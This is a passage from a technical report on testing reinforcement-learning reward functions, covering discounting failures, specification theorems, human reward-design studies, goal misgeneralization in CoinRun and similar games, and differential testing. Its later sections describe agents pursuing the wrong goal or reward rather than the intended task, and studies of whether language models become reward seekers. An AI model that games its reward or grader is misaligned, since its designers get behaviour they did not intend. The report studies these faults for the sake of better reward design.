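Even with the goal reward withheld, the specification can break when a route gets longer. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, note that standard discounting gives a run γᵏ if it first reaches the target at step k. This has one more factor of γ than the calculation above, but the extra factor applies to every route, so it changes no comparison. At γ = 0.8, a route that always reaches the goal in 10 steps is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. A one-step gamble that succeeds with probability 0.2 and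 otherwise leaves the agent stuck is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The optimal policy therefore takes the gamble and fails four times out of five, even though the longer route always succeeds.

The next table gives the success probability above which a one-step gamble beats a certain route.

| Discount factor | Certain route of 10 steps | Certain route of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | less than one in a billion |
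| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The logic that Littman and colleagues propose has the same weakness. Its operators have a fixed chance of expiring on each step, so that an agent can learn the task in finite time. A 20 percent chance of expiry acts just like γ = 0.8, and they acknowledge that the resulting policies tend to favour quick success.

### Why every discount factor fails somewhere

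A higher discount factor helps on any given map, but Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no single value is high enough for all maps.

They define an **optimality-preserving translation** as a procedure that constructs a reward from the task, states, actions, starting state and labels, without using the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal under the reward must also be optimal for the task. In this report's terms, the reward must be valid in every environment that differs only in its dynamics.

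Their Theorem 1 concerns reachability, the task of maximising the chance of ever reaching a target. For some sets of states and actions, every reward machine with discounting fails at some transition probabilities. The proof uses an agent with two actions. Action a1 takes the agent straight to the target with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. Action a2 takes it to a waiting room, which it leaves for the target with probability q on each step.

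The proof compares two settings of these probabilities:

1. Let p₁ = 1 and q = 0. Now a1 always reaches the target and a2 never does, so a valid reward must give a1 a higher return by some margin ε.
2. Lower p₁ to just below 1 and raise q to just above 0. Now a2 is right, because the agent is sure to leave the waiting room eventually, while a1 sometimes fails.
3. If q is tiny, the agent will almost certainly still be waiting after t steps. By choosing t large enough, we can make all the discounted reward after step t worth less than ε/2.
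4. The return for a2 has therefore hardly changed since the first setting, and neither has the return for a1. Action a1 still has the higher return, and it is now the wrong choice.

Take the ordinary reward of 1 for reaching the target, and suppose a1 succeeds 90 percent of the time. At γ = 0.8, its expected return is 0.72.

| Chance q of leaving the waiting room per step | Return for a2 at γ = 0.8 | Discount factor needed for a2 to be optimal |
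|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | above 0.947 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | above 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | above 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | above 0.99989 |

Action a2 is correct in every row and always reaches the target. For any discount factor below 1, a small enough q breaks the reward.

Giving the machine more memory does not help. Alur and colleagues point out that their proof never uses the memory limit, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. They add that a small change extends the proof to safety tasks, in which the agent must never enter a forbidden state.

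The theorem still allows a reward that works over a limited range. If the designer knows that q is at least 0.01 and that a1 succeeds at most 90 percent of the time, γ = 0.999 is high enough. But the designer often doesn't know the range. Chang and Bansal make this objection to earlier methods that turn logical tasks into rewards. Those methods are correct only past a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities. The designer also can't simply set γ to 0.999999 to be safe, because most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1 (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*).

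### Rewards that ignore delay

Theorem 2 of Alur and colleagues avoids this problem by having the agent maximise the limit average, which is its reward per step over the very long run, instead of a discounted sum. For reachability, the reward machine gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent reaches the target and 1 per step forever after. A run that reaches the target has a long-run average of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of reaching the target. For a safety task, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

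A similar machine handles the slipping example. It gives a reward of 1 on every step once the agent has reached the goal, but never gives any if the agent touches a bad state first. Action a1 then has an average reward of 0, and a2 has an average of 1 − p. The certain ten-step route averages 1 and the gamble averages 0.2. The machine uses only the labels "goal" and "bad", so it also works on other maps, as long as the labels are right.

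But under the average reward, an agent that arrives after a million steps scores as well as one that arrives after ten. If the designer cares about time, as with the delivery robot and its ten minutes, the average reward doesn't capture that.

A designer can also keep an ordinary sum and drop the discount. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out five axioms about a designer's preferences over what might happen in a run. If and only if the preferences satisfy them, some reward function represents the preferences, together with a discount that can differ between transitions and can equal 1. Write t for the next transition and h for everything after it. The value u of a run then satisfies

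u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

These values capture the intent in the slipping example:

| Transition | Reward r(t) | Discount γ(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Into the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Into a bad state | 0 | 0 |
| Any other | 0 | 1 |

A discount of 0 removes all later rewards, so it has the same effect as ending the episode. A run is worth 1 if the agent reaches the goal cleanly and 0 otherwise, so the expected values are again 0 for a1 and 1 − p for a2. Nothing in the table depends on the map or on p, because the environment affects how likely each run is but not how much the designer values it. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because Alur and colleagues require every discount to be strictly below 1.

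However, dropping the discount makes learning harder. The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on γ being below 1. Also, suppose an agent is next to the goal and can either enter it or step back. Without discounting, both actions have a value of 1, because the agent can always return later. An agent that chooses arbitrarily between equally valued actions could therefore put off entering the goal forever.

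Chang and Bansal avoid this by assuming that the agent can't stay forever among the non-terminal states. Under that assumption, they prove that Q-learning without a discount converges to the true probabilities of reaching the target. Their proof uses the expected time until the run ends where such proofs normally use the discount factor. In other environments, each region where the agent could stay forever must first be merged into a single state. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, also learn the task without converting it to a reward. Their algorithm builds up an estimate of the transition probabilities in stages, and from some stage on it produces only optimal policies. That stage depends on properties of the environment that the tester doesn't know, so the tester can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

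These methods are useful to a tester even if the final agent will train on a discounted reward. They give the best achievable chance of success in each environment, which the tester can compare with the chance of success under the policy that is optimal for the written reward.

A fixed deadline also makes the problem easier. If the agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal within T steps, its expected return is the probability of arriving by step T. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates the fundamental limits of tasks without a time limit from practical methods for tasks with one. But T has to match the deadline the designer intends. With T = 9, the guaranteed ten-step route has an expected return of 0 and the 20 percent gamble is optimal.

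### Tasks that never finish

Some tasks never end. For example, a patrol robot might have to visit its charger infinitely often, written □◇ charger in temporal logic. Every reward machine that takes only labels as input fails on this task in some environment, even with average rewards (Alur and colleagues, Theorem 3).

Suppose the simplest machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, and the robot has two options. A patrol route passes the charger every 1,000 steps without fail. A gamble leaves the robot parked at the charger forever with probability 0.9 and breaks the robot with probability 0.1. The patrol route averages a reward of 0.001 per step and the gamble an expected 0.9, so the optimal policy is to gamble. But the patrol route is the right choice because it is certain to satisfy the task.

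A designer might change the machine to give a reward of 1 on every step, as long as the robot has visited the charger within the last 1,000 steps. This works on the current map but fails on one where the loop takes a million steps. The proof shows that every such machine fails in some environment. A valid machine must give a higher average reward for constant visits than for none. Because its memory is finite, those two averages differ by at least some fixed amount. The tester then builds an environment where visits are so rare that their average reward is within half that amount of the average for no visits. A gamble on constant visits, with a success probability just below 1, then has a higher average reward than the rare visits.

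The proof assumes that a single machine has to work on every map. Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer who knows the states and actions, but not the transition probabilities, could build a suitable machine for each map. Le and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that this is possible for every task in linear temporal logic, and for a somewhat larger class called ω-regular tasks.

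Some goals can only be expressed by a reward with memory, such as Le and colleagues' example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then parks forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that parks from the start. This is true even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

Their reward machine tracks progress on the task, which transitions have occurred, and whether the agent has deviated from the recommended actions. It uses the recorded transitions to identify regions where the agent could stay forever while satisfying the task. Each region has one recommended action per state. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in one of these regions and has followed the recommended actions. The reward stops if the agent deviates, but the agent can earn it again after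 discovering a new transition.

The recommended actions close a loophole. Suppose a robot must visit room B infinitely often, and in room A it can either stay put or go to B and back. It could satisfy this task without ever leaving the two rooms. But if the machine gave a reward of 1 just for being in either room, a robot that never left A would earn the maximum reward. The machine therefore gives this reward in room A only if the robot heads for B.

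On the patrol route, this machine eventually rewards every step of the 1,000-step loop, not only the visits to the charger. The patrol's average reward is 1 and the gamble's is 0.9, so the optimal policy is to patrol. A machine that uses only labels can't do this because it can't distinguish a long stretch of a patrol from a robot that has stopped patrolling.

The machine also needs only a record of which transitions are possible, not their probabilities, and the agent discovers those transitions as it goes. If a loop that looked closed has a one-in-a-million exit, the agent will eventually take it, and the machine will update its record. Mistakes before then don't affect the long-run average.

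Le and colleagues prove that the translation is correct in two steps. First, no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the task. Second, for every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the original policy's probability of satisfying the task. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability, and any policy that attains the highest average reward also attains the highest probability. Similarly, a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best probability.

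This machine would be hard to use on anything large because it has to track which set of transitions has occurred, so its size grows exponentially with the number of transitions. If the designer already knows which transitions are possible, a much smaller machine will do. The result also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can observe all of them. There is no bound on training time, partly because tiny errors in the estimated probabilities can change which policy is best. Le and colleagues' learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1, and Palasamudram and colleagues object that this doesn't indicate when the optimal policy will appear.

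Kazemi and colleagues get a more practical translation by restricting the environment and the tasks. In the basic version of their method, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The tasks must be ones that no early mistake can ruin, such as "infinitely often" tasks. In such an environment, the best achievable chance of satisfying one of these tasks is always 0 or 1. The gamble in the proof of Theorem 3 can't arise, because a broken robot would have to be able to recover. A designer who wants to use this method should therefore first check whether any damage is irreversible.

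### One reward for a list of environments

All the results so far concern rewards that must work under any transition probabilities. Often the designer needs a reward that works in only a few known environments, such as a dry floor, a wet floor and an icy one. If these environments share the same states and actions, an algorithm can find such a reward in polynomial time or establish that none exists (Abel and colleagues, Proposition 4.6).

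The method works because a policy's return is a linear function of the rewards. For each policy, the algorithm calculates the expected discounted number of visits to every state–action pair. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve many such inequalities at once.

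If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Any other policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and this sequence must pass through one of these neighbours before it enters the acceptable set. So if the acceptable policies outperform the neighbours, they also outperform all other policies. To cover several environments, the algorithm puts all their inequalities into the same program.

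Polynomial time here means polynomial in the length of the designer's list of policies, which can be huge. The rewards must also be able to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem becomes NP-hard when rewards must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, so an efficient general method for that version is unlikely.

The slipping example shows what the program does. Let x be the reward in the bad state on a1's route and y the reward in the bad state where the agent gets stuck. With γ = 0.8 and a goal reward of 1, a2 is optimal when 5py − x > 0.8p. For slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, that gives

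0.5y − x > 0.08 and 1.5y − x > 0.24

If both bad states must have the same reward, there is no solution, because p = 0.1 requires a penalty above 0.16 and p = 0.3 requires a bonus above 0.48. If the rewards can differ, x = −1 and y = 0 satisfy both inequalities and work for every p below 1. The agent needs no penalty for getting stuck, since it already loses the goal reward.

Littman and colleagues assume that all bad states carry the same penalty when they conclude that no reward function works at p = 0.3. This is reasonable if the designer wants one rule for anything labelled "bad". The solution with two different values depends on this map. If someone later opens a way from the unpenalised state to the goal, the agent can pass through that state without penalty.

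A single reward that works in every environment on the list may not exist, even when each environment has one of its own. Abel and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.7, using two environments with three states each. From the start state, the agent moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever it does. In environment X, action a1 then keeps the agent where it is and a2 moves it to the other state. In environment Y, the effects are swapped. The task is to take a1 in state 1 and a2 in state 2.

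| Environment | What the task requires | A reward that works |
|---|---|---|
| X | Stay in state 1, leave state 2 | +1 in state 1, −1 in state 2 |
| Y | Leave state 1, stay in state 2 | −1 in state 1, +1 in state 2 |

No single reward can make state 1 the better place to stay in X and state 2 the better place to stay in Y. Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice, the designer in their paper, has to know exactly which environment her agent will face.

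That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, a reward of +1 for a1 in state 1 and +1 for a2 in state 2 works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards that also depend on the action, but they don't give one.

A reward that depends on the action can make any chosen policy optimal under all transition probabilities by giving 1 only for the moves that policy would make. In the slipping example, that means rewarding the agent for choosing a2. But this captures the designer's intent only if the right moves stay the same. If someone clears the table out of a1's path, a1 becomes the clean and certain route, but the agent is still rewarded for choosing a2 and risking a slip.

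How Alice states the task also matters, because she lists moves, and the same moves have opposite effects in X and Y. If she really wants the agent to spend its time in state 1, then a reward of +1 in state 1 works in both environments, and the agent uses different actions to get there. When the linear program finds no solution, the tester should check whether the acceptable policies describe the same outcome in every environment before attributing the failure to the reward.

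## Solving the task in every configuration, and telling reward faults from learning faults

The slipping example involves a single decision, so a tester can find its breaking point by hand. A grid with a hundred states has too many possible routes for that, but a computer can solve it exactly in every configuration. This doesn't use a learning algorithm, so if the resulting behaviour is bad, the reward is at fault.

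### The procedure for small environments

1. List the configurations, meaning every combination of the things that vary and that the reward should survive.
2. In each one, compute the optimal policy under the written reward, with the discount factor and ending rules the agent will train with.
3. In each one, also compute the best policy by the task metric.
4. Score both policies by the metric and record the difference.

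If the difference is zero in every configuration, the reward is valid in all of them. Reporting each configuration is better than reporting an average, because a reward that fails completely in only one of twelve configurations still averages 92 percent.

The usual solver for small problems is value iteration. It starts with a guess V at the return the agent can expect from each state, and keeps replacing the guess by

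V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Each update sets a state's value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, for the action that makes this total largest. The tester stops when no value changes by more than a tolerance θ. Every value is then within θγ/(1 − γ) of the true one. With θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that margin is 0.99, which is too wide if the rival behaviours differ in return by less than that. Using a smaller θ takes little extra computation.

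Checking one optimal policy isn't enough when several tie. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it would pass the test if the solver happened to return a good one. The tester can instead keep all the actions that tie for best in each state, then find the policy that uses only those actions and scores worst on the metric. If that policy scores as well as the best policy, the reward is valid. This works for any γ below 1.

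The metric also has to be a sum over steps for the same solver to handle it. If the metric depends on the past, as "hold the cube for two seconds" does, the tester adds a counter to the state.

### Thirty experts write a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on rewards that people had written. They adapted the grid from Singh and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls between them. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, and becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

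A reward consists of four numbers, for these states in order:

- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- thirsty but not hungry
- neither

The metric itself is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1], and every available algorithm could learn from it. The participants therefore had a valid reward from the start, but 97 percent of them wrote a more elaborate one.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, but passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

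There are 12 ways to place food and water in different corners. Depending on the placement, they are 3 to 9 steps apart on the small grid and 5 to 16 on the large one. For each placement, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to solve the task twice, once under the metric and once under the participant's reward and discount factor. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes and called the reward valid if the two policies scored the same by the metric.

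| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water close together | Valid with them far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six by six | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Four by four | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Eleven people had written a reward that worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. Trial and error could easily miss this failure, because each new agent kept one random placement throughout training and only a third of the placements put food and water in opposite corners. Participants had to train at least three agents, and those who trained exactly three had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing such a placement. Checking all 12 placements always includes the opposite corners, and a computer can do it in seconds on grids of 64 or 144 states.

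### Where one expert's reward breaks

Participant P23's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found it valid when food and water were close together, but when the two were as far apart as possible, the optimal policy was to stay hungry but not thirsty. A rough calculation of the average reward per step, which is not in their paper, shows why.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is always hungry and is thirsty about a tenth of the time. Its average reward per step is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.445.

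The alternative is to walk d steps to the food, eat until thirst sets in, and walk back. Thirst takes 10 steps to arrive on average. Sometimes it arrives on the way, and the agent has to turn round early, so the average outward walk is

m = 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ᵈ)

steps. The agent spends m steps walking out at 0.5 each, 10 − m steps eating at 1.0 each, and m steps walking back at −0.05 each. The average reward is therefore

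(0.5m + (10 − m) − 0.05m) / (10 + m)

| Steps between food and water | Average reward for trips to the food | Average reward for staying at the water | Share of steps without hunger on trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.445 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.445 | 42% |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.445 | 24% |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.445 | 10% |

The reward stops capturing the designer's intent when the distance increases from 7 to 8 steps. At 9 steps, the agent gives up eating altogether for a gain of about 0.03 per step. The calculation leaves out discounting, the 200-step limit and the step spent drinking. Counting the drinking step lowers the averages for distances of 3 and 9 steps to about 0.62 and 0.38, which doesn't change the result at either distance.

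The cause is the reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. If that reward is 0 instead, trips at 9 steps average about 0.22 and staying averages slightly below zero. P23 seems to have known this, remarking at some point in the session that a positive reward for that state was a mistake because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

### Scoring states one at a time

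In Booth and colleagues' study, 83 percent of participants described deciding how good each state was and giving it a matching number. Participant P25, for example, ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty highest and being both lowest, judged thirst worse than hunger, and arrived at [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The optimal policy under that reward is to drink forever. By the same rough calculation, this holds when food and water are 9 steps apart, where staying averages 0.17 and trips average −0.03, but when they are 3 steps apart, the trips are better.

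P25's list ranks individual states reasonably, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. It may collect more by staying forever in a mediocre state than by taking a long walk to a good one. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards. They cite an earlier study that found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

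A designer can catch many of these errors without a solver. For each state the agent could stay in or keep returning to, the designer can compare the average reward per step for doing so with the average over a full round of the intended behaviour, including the uneventful steps, which increase in number as the map grows.

### Valid rewards that an algorithm learns badly from

A valid reward can also produce a bad agent. Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and removed the combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes and ranked the rewards by the number of steps without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

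| Settings compared | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings. Ignoring ties, 0.12 means the two settings rank two rewards in the same order about 56 percent of the time, only slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

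The first three rows don't isolate learning, because a different discount factor can affect how the agent learns and also make some rewards invalid. The learning rate affects only how the agent learns, so the last row is better evidence about learning. Random variation between runs also lowers these figures. Anyone repeating the experiment should rank the rewards twice under identical settings to see how high the correlation can get despite that variation.

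One example shows that agents can learn poorly from a valid reward. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent can't escape the penalties by stopping early. It can only do better by spending more time neither hungry nor thirsty, which takes the same trips that the metric requires. The reward is therefore valid, near or far. With γ = 0.8, the agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode during training. With γ = 0.99, they averaged about 6.

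More training, a better algorithm or different settings might well fix that. The same changes would make P23's agent stay at the water more reliably, since staying there is optimal. So a tester should not rewrite a reward just because an agent trained on it did badly.

Booth and colleagues found similar effects when they changed the algorithm. They took 107 rewards that participants had written, all valid in the easy placements, and trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, one reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with DDQN and 107 steps with A2C. When they repeated that comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was real, but picking the most extreme case had exaggerated it.

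Participants also tended to settle on rewards that suited one algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy placements. Of these, 15 (68 percent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of the three neural-network algorithms. For example, P20 discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. By the rough calculation above, the second reward is valid even at 9 steps, so its poor score comes from the learner.

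The 68 percent figure uses a generous definition, since doing worse with any one of three algorithms was enough to count. Participants could also earn a $10 bonus if the combination they submitted did well, so they had little reason to care about other algorithms. But the habit behind the figure, designing rewards by trial and error, is common. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way.

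### Comparing returns in large environments

Nobody can compute the optimal policy for most simulators, let alone for a real robot. When a trained agent misbehaves in one of these settings, a tester can still compare the written reward for the bad behaviour with the reward the intended behaviour would earn.

To tell a reward fault from a learning fault, the tester needs an example of the intended behaviour in the same configuration. The example can come from a human operator, a script, a planner, or an agent trained directly on the task metric. The tester then computes the returns of the intended and learned behaviours, using the same discount factor and termination rules for both.

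| Case | Return for the bad behaviour | Return for the intended behaviour | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with the goal 30 steps away | −1 | −20 | The reward |
| P23's reward, food 9 steps away | 0.445 per step | 0.41 per step | The reward |
| Jueng's grid, pit worth +5 | 4.0 | 6.38 | The learner |
| Jueng's grid, pit worth +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | The reward |

If the bad behaviour earns more than the example, the reward is at fault, provided that the example shows the task done well. In a corridor with the goal 8 steps away, walking straight there earns +2. A clumsy demonstrator who takes 15 steps earns −5, less than the −1 for the pit, and could make a valid reward look broken. If the two returns are equal, the reward is also invalid, because the learner could settle on either behaviour.

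If the bad behaviour earns less than the intended one, the agent missed a higher return and the learning is at fault. This doesn't prove that the reward is valid, because some third behaviour might earn more than both. An agent that lacks the skill to flip the Lego block would earn less than one that stacks it, and the tester would discover flipping only when a more skilled agent did it.

It then helps to train a new agent from scratch in the new configuration, under the same reward. If the new agent does the task, the old agent's training did not carry over. If the new agent also fails and still earns less reward than the example, the algorithm can't find the better behaviour, and the tester needs a stronger algorithm before deciding anything about the reward.

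### Tasks that nobody could do

Sometimes no example of the intended behaviour exists because the task is impossible. If a pallet blocks the only door, every policy fails, whatever the reward. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for identifying such cases. In differential testing, a software engineering method, a tester runs two independent programs on the same input and investigates any disagreement.

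AIProbe generates varied configurations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal intervals and draws from every interval. A planner then searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state. The planner has the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's reward, model or policy. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner finds a plan where the agent failed, and an environment error if no plan exists.

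In one test domain, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Of 10,000 configurations, about 6,815 had no safe route. An agent with a correct model and reward solved all the others, but a tester who only counted failures would have recorded a failure rate of 68 percent. An agent whose reward lacked the penalty for lava failed in about 2,138 of the 3,185 configurations that had a safe route.

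An "agent error" can have several causes. Mehta and colleagues changed the reward in one version of the agent, left lava out of the agent's description of the world in a second, and did both in a third. All three versions produced the same number of errors. They say AIProbe, by design, doesn't locate the cause, so the tester still has to compare returns.

Even in the first version, the missing penalty may not fully explain the failures. Stepping in lava ends the run, so a planner whose model included this rule would go around the lava to collect the 100 points for the goal, with or without a penalty. Presumably, in the agent's model, stepping in lava didn't end the run. Solving the task exactly, using the written reward and the true ending rules, would show whether the missing penalty is enough to cause the failures.

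The number of errors is also a poor way to rank rewards. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, replacing the reward with a deliberately faulty one cut the average number of agent errors from 263 to 125. In the logs, agents with faulty models or rewards flew faster and so got clear of the other aircraft.

The planner only works in environments where the same action always has the same effect, so Mehta and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of error for a simulated two-legged walker. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 configurations, which doesn't show that those configurations are impossible. The planner can also try an action in the simulator and back up if it goes wrong, so it may find a task possible even when an agent that can't sense an obstacle, like Hao's robot arm, has no reliable way to do it.

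### CoinRun and the wrong goal

CoinRun, the game with the moved coin, is the best-known example of a learning fault. The game rewards the agent only for collecting the coin, so the agent earns less by running past it.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels, then tested them with the coin always placed at random. For each agent, they counted two kinds of failure separately: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of random placements during training rose. A single success rate would not distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal.

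Comparing returns is harder in two of their other experiments. In one, an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always chose the star. A reward for reaching the yellow gem doesn't cover either object, so the tester has to ask the designer before there are any returns to compare.

In the other, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce, and where they were plentiful it collected all of them before opening the last chest. Koch and colleagues note that the detour lowers the discounted return, so the fault is in the agent. Without discounting, and with enough time to finish, the detour would not lower the return. If the designer cared about speed, the reward would then be faulty too.

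*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how many distinguishing levels training needs. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly on the right one, as when the coin is not at the end. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal falls short of the best return by at most 1 on the distinguishing levels and matches it on the rest, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, the agent may have the wrong goal and still look fully trained.

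They describe 2 percent as enough to prevent the problem in CoinRun, but the threshold varied in their own experiments. A simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze, and ordinary training taught it the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a version of the keys-and-chests task, but 1 percent was enough when the cheese usually lay on a dish. Selecting levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return usually lowered the threshold. However, one such method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when its estimates of that shortfall were poor.

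Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that it may not be. The designer is least likely to have had these unusual levels in mind. If the reward is wrong there, extra training on them teaches the agent the error, so it is safer to check the reward in those levels before the extra training.

An agent's earlier training can also affect its goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested 108 such agents in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent: a single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in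 90 percent of the others.

So an agent can steadily pursue something that its current reward doesn't encourage. Agents still preferred features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. A tester who reuses an old agent to save time could therefore mistake a leftover goal for a fault in the new reward, which is another reason to train from scratch.

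These agents usually followed shape more than colour, whereas Koch and colleagues' agent chose the yellow star over the red gem, so it would be risky to assume in advance which feature an agent will follow.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varying the training levels makes goals like "run to the end" less likely, but it may encourage seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model, proposes this as a hypothesis.

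If a developer spreads the same amount of training over 1,000 tasks instead of 10, a habit that helps in only one task gets a hundredth as much reinforcement. Working out what earns reward in the current task, and then doing it, helps in every task, so it gets as much reinforcement as before. In the toy model, enough variety in training can make such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

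Testing this kind of argument requires measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to measure whether language models come to prioritize whatever produces their reward, such as a grader, over the intended task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their effect on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find it. This was a small project on one model, so it doesn't rule out the effect elsewhere.

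A skilled reward-seeking agent would behave much like an exact solver. It would go to the coin wherever the designer put it, and in the 30-step corridor it would step into the pit.

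## Searching for environments that expose a fault

Testing a reward in every configuration stops being practical once several things vary at once. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) studies a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a road with two other cars and two traffic cones. Varying only the starting positions of those four objects gives about 274,000 environments. At the reported speed, the planner could solve all of them for one reward in about half an hour. But someone also has to judge the behaviour, which would take about 760 hours at ten seconds per environment. So the tester has to choose which environments to look at.

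The simplest method is to test the reward in a random sample of environments. If a reward fails in one environment in 1,000, the tester must check about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is worth deploying.

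### Searching for the worst case

Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of test runs needed to find a failure by training a neural network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. The search draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

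| Task | Median episodes to find a failure, random | Median episodes, guided search |
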